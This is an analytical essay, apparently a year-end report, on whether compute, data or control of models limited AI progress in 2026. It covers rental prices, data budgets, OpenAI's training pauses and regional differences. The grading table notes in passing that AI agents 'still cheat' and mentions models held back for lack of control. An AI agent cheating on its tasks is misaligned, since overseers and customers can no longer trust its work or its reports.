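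Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections, and that the falls are mostly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that lack such connections. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so many small clusters can't replace a large one.

Musk's company sells both kinds, so he benefits if customers believe him. But its own search for chips supports part of his claim. SpaceX wanted GB300 chips to run its Grok models so that it could use Colossus 2 entirely for training, and it would accept only chips that were already running. A company that expected a general glut would have less reason to hurry. SpaceX's price cut is also consistent with the claim, since it lowered the price for small customers to about what large ones already paid.

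New supply for small and medium-sized renters and a continued shortage of large clusters therefore explain most of the evidence. Weaker demand may also have contributed, and a few weeks of prices can't rule it out. In the summer, critics had already taken Meta's talk of leasing out spare compute as a sign of overbuilding, but rents rose afterwards. If rents for large clusters also fell through 2027 while laboratories stopped looking for more, that would be much stronger evidence that compute no longer limited AI progress.

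### What laboratories spend on data

Laboratories spend far less on data than on compute. According to Transformer, they spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, after rapid growth over two years, and tens of billions on compute. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to testimony from its president cited by Epoch AI.

The comparison understates what data costs, because some of the compute is used to produce data. Transformer cites guesses of around 20%. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute and was expected to use $9 billion of it for research and development and the rest for serving customers. At the same ratio, research would take about $28 billion in 2026. One-fifth of that is nearly $6 billion, and one-fifth of OpenAI's total compute spending would be $10 billion. Either amount could exceed what OpenAI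 pays outside suppliers for data, and neither includes the wages of employees who prepare data.

Data can be a large constraint even if it takes a small share of the budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion on outside data and $50 billion on compute. Suppose also that 10% more data would speed up progress by 1%, and 10% more compute would speed it up by 5%. The extra data would cost $200 million and the extra compute $5 billion, so each extra dollar spent on data would speed up progress five times as much as a dollar spent on compute.

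A company in that position should move money to data until an extra dollar helps equally in both places. If it doesn't, either the assumed benefit is wrong or the company can't find more good data to buy. In the second case, spending stays low because the shortage is severe. Peter McIntyre's complaint that companies that expand too fast produce slop suggests this happens in some specialities. So does a late-November headline in The Information about biotech companies not wanting to give Anthropic the drug data it wants.

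Laboratories have shown that they will pay heavily for what they consider essential. Google's $2.7 billion for the Shazeer deal would buy more than a million training tasks at $2,000 each, the top of the usual range. If having only a few hundred experts were holding back a $50 billion programme, we would expect companies to offer them enormous fees and the price of good tasks to have soared. The tasks still cost much less than star researchers. This is only moderate evidence against a severe shortage, because one expert can't do the work of ten at any price, and no public index tracks the price of expert work, so a rise could go unnoticed.

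The growth of data spending is easier to interpret than its size, because companies that increase a budget from very little to billions in two years must expect the data to help. But they also increased spending on compute, so their budgets show that they wanted more of both but don't show which one limited them more.

### Delays compared with the time between models

Control of the models has no market price, and the extra compute for monitoring is only part of what control requires. OpenAI's delays are more informative because the company stated their cause. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and stopped frontier training for 11 days in September, about 25 days in all.

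How long that is depends on what we count as the next model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about 13 months later. The summer pause lasted about 4% of that interval. The hold on the largest planned training run lasted longer, but even a two-month hold would have been about 15% of the interval.

OpenAI also released smaller upgrades between those releases. GPT-5.5 was available by May 2026, GPT-5.6 followed, GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. The gaps were roughly two to three months, so a two-week pause is about a fifth of the usual gap. The September pause fell between the last two releases, which were still no more than 11 weeks apart. OpenAI may have finished much of the training for GPT-6.2 before the pause, in which case the delay could appear in a later model.

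Anthropic's government-ordered withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a quarter of the time between models. Delays caused by a lack of control over models were therefore noticeable in 2026, but each was much shorter than that interval.

Customers waited longer for chips. Someone who tried to rent a new cluster in April had to wait four or five months, until August or September. By late November, a large order took about three months. A laboratory waiting for extra chips continues to train on the ones it has, so these delays aren't directly comparable with a pause, which stops a training run.

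The laboratories' staffing is another sign of what limits progress. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, it gave up work on products that customers would have paid for. Companies do this when they expect safety work to help more than the next feature, although an embarrassing incident can also prompt it.

### The three limits and the three kinds of progress

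The table grades the strength of the evidence that each limit slowed each kind of progress in 2026. A strong grade means we can be fairly sure a slowdown happened, even if the delay was short.

| Limit | Training a stronger model | Releasing it | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Moderate. OpenAI gave up projects, and Google's teams competed for chips | Weak. Anthropic restricted one model partly to save capacity, but also for security | Strong. Chips sold out in spring, and Anthropic raised usage limits when it got more |
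| Data | Moderate. Spending grew fast, and some experts are hard to find at any price | None. Training is already over | Weak. Some owners of specialist data refuse to share it |
| Control | Strong, for a delay of weeks. OpenAI twice paused training and stated why | Strong, for a delay of weeks. OpenAI held back Astra, and the US government had two Anthropic models withdrawn | Weak. Agents still cheat, but customers used them far more than before |

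The evidence points to compute as a limit more clearly for wide use of AI than for training. Rental prices and usage limits respond directly to customers' demand, but when a laboratory drops a project, there is no public record of what it would have achieved. Slow organisational change also limits wide use and may matter more than data, compute or control, but it does not cause chips to sell out.

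For training, the grades partly reflect what companies disclose. OpenAI announced its pauses, but laboratories don't announce delays caused by poor data, such as badly written tasks from legal experts. These delays could be common without outsiders knowing.

### Leading American laboratories

The leading American laboratories can outbid almost everyone for chips. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI reports that the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than before, although better chips would add to the computing power.

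These laboratories also get the best terms. Lenders trust their long contracts, especially when a large cloud company guarantees the payments, and a laboratory that orders 50 or 100 megawatts at once can influence how the owner designs the cluster. They are the last to run out of chips, though a shortage still costs them money and forces them to drop projects.

Control is a bigger concern for the leading laboratories than for anyone else, because they train the strongest models. A laboratory a year behind can often use safeguards that the leaders have already tested, while OpenAI had to work out for itself how to contain Astra. The November reports about models that could not be released concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. More chips would help these companies with research and serving customers, but a better method of control might bring their best internal models to the public sooner.

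### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Chinese laboratories face a shortage of chips that money can't easily relieve. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes American controls as aiming to deny China powerful AI computing. It analyses the B30A, a proposed export version of the B300 with half the performance at half the price. Two B30As would give a buyer roughly the power of one B300 for the same money, so IFP expected the B30A to provide much the same capabilities. Limiting the performance of each chip therefore does little unless the total number is limited too.

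Renting chips abroad was one way around the controls. In November 2026 new American rules barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. Parekh cites SemiAnalysis's view that the rules will probably send more chips to the United States. The rules can therefore lower rents for American startups while making compute scarcer for Chinese ones, a shortage that American rental indexes can't measure.

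Distillation makes up for part of that shortage, but it doesn't help run the finished model for hundreds of millions of users. Compute is therefore the most likely binding constraint on Chinese laboratories, in both training and wide use. Relaxing US export controls would probably speed up their progress more than any plausible increase in their data budgets.

Control limits Chinese laboratories differently. Several release models that anyone can download, and they can't withdraw them afterwards. Moonshot has filtered its training data, but no Chinese laboratory is known to have paused training as OpenAI did.

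### Small firms and universities

The shortage hit small firms hardest for most of 2026. Cloud providers that once rented chips by the hour began asking startups for multi-year contracts, prepayments of up to 30% and a guarantor for the rest, 量子位 reports. A startup could run out of money if it rented too much, or be unable to serve its customers if it rented too little.

They also paid more for each chip. Before SpaceX's cut, small customers paid $15 to $15.50 an hour, 25 to 55% more than the $10 to $12 that large customers paid. Renting 1,000 Blackwell chips for a month cost about $11 million at $15 an hour per chip and costs about $8 million at $11. The startup programme Y Combinator tried to help by setting up a cluster for its companies in July, and venture-capital firms began to advertise access to chips.

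The November fall should help these companies most, because the new supply is mostly shorter leases. Those that signed expensive long contracts earlier in the year won't benefit, and some are now trying to sublet. The same firm can therefore have gone from too little compute to too much within a year, which is better evidence of the risks of long contracts than of the state of the world's chip supply.

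Universities have similar problems but no prospect of growing revenue. A research group with a fixed grant could rent 28% less H100 time at March 2026 prices than at October 2025 prices. The RL study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. At H100 contract rates, 400,000 hours would have cost $680,000 in October and $940,000 in March. Most academic groups could not afford either amount.

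The high cost of renting computing power also limits what the public can learn about data and control. Many open experiments on data and training methods use models with a few hundred million parameters because larger ones cost too much. University researchers may have excellent ideas about learning from less data or controlling models, but they often can't test them at the scale where the answers matter.

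Small firms usually start from someone else's model, so they rarely need trillions of tokens. They lack enough examples from their own trade, although a hospital supplier or an insurer may already hold data that no frontier laboratory can buy. They depend on the companies whose models they use for control of those models. If a laboratory restricts a model to 40 organisations, a startup outside that group can't gain access by renting more chips or hiring more experts.
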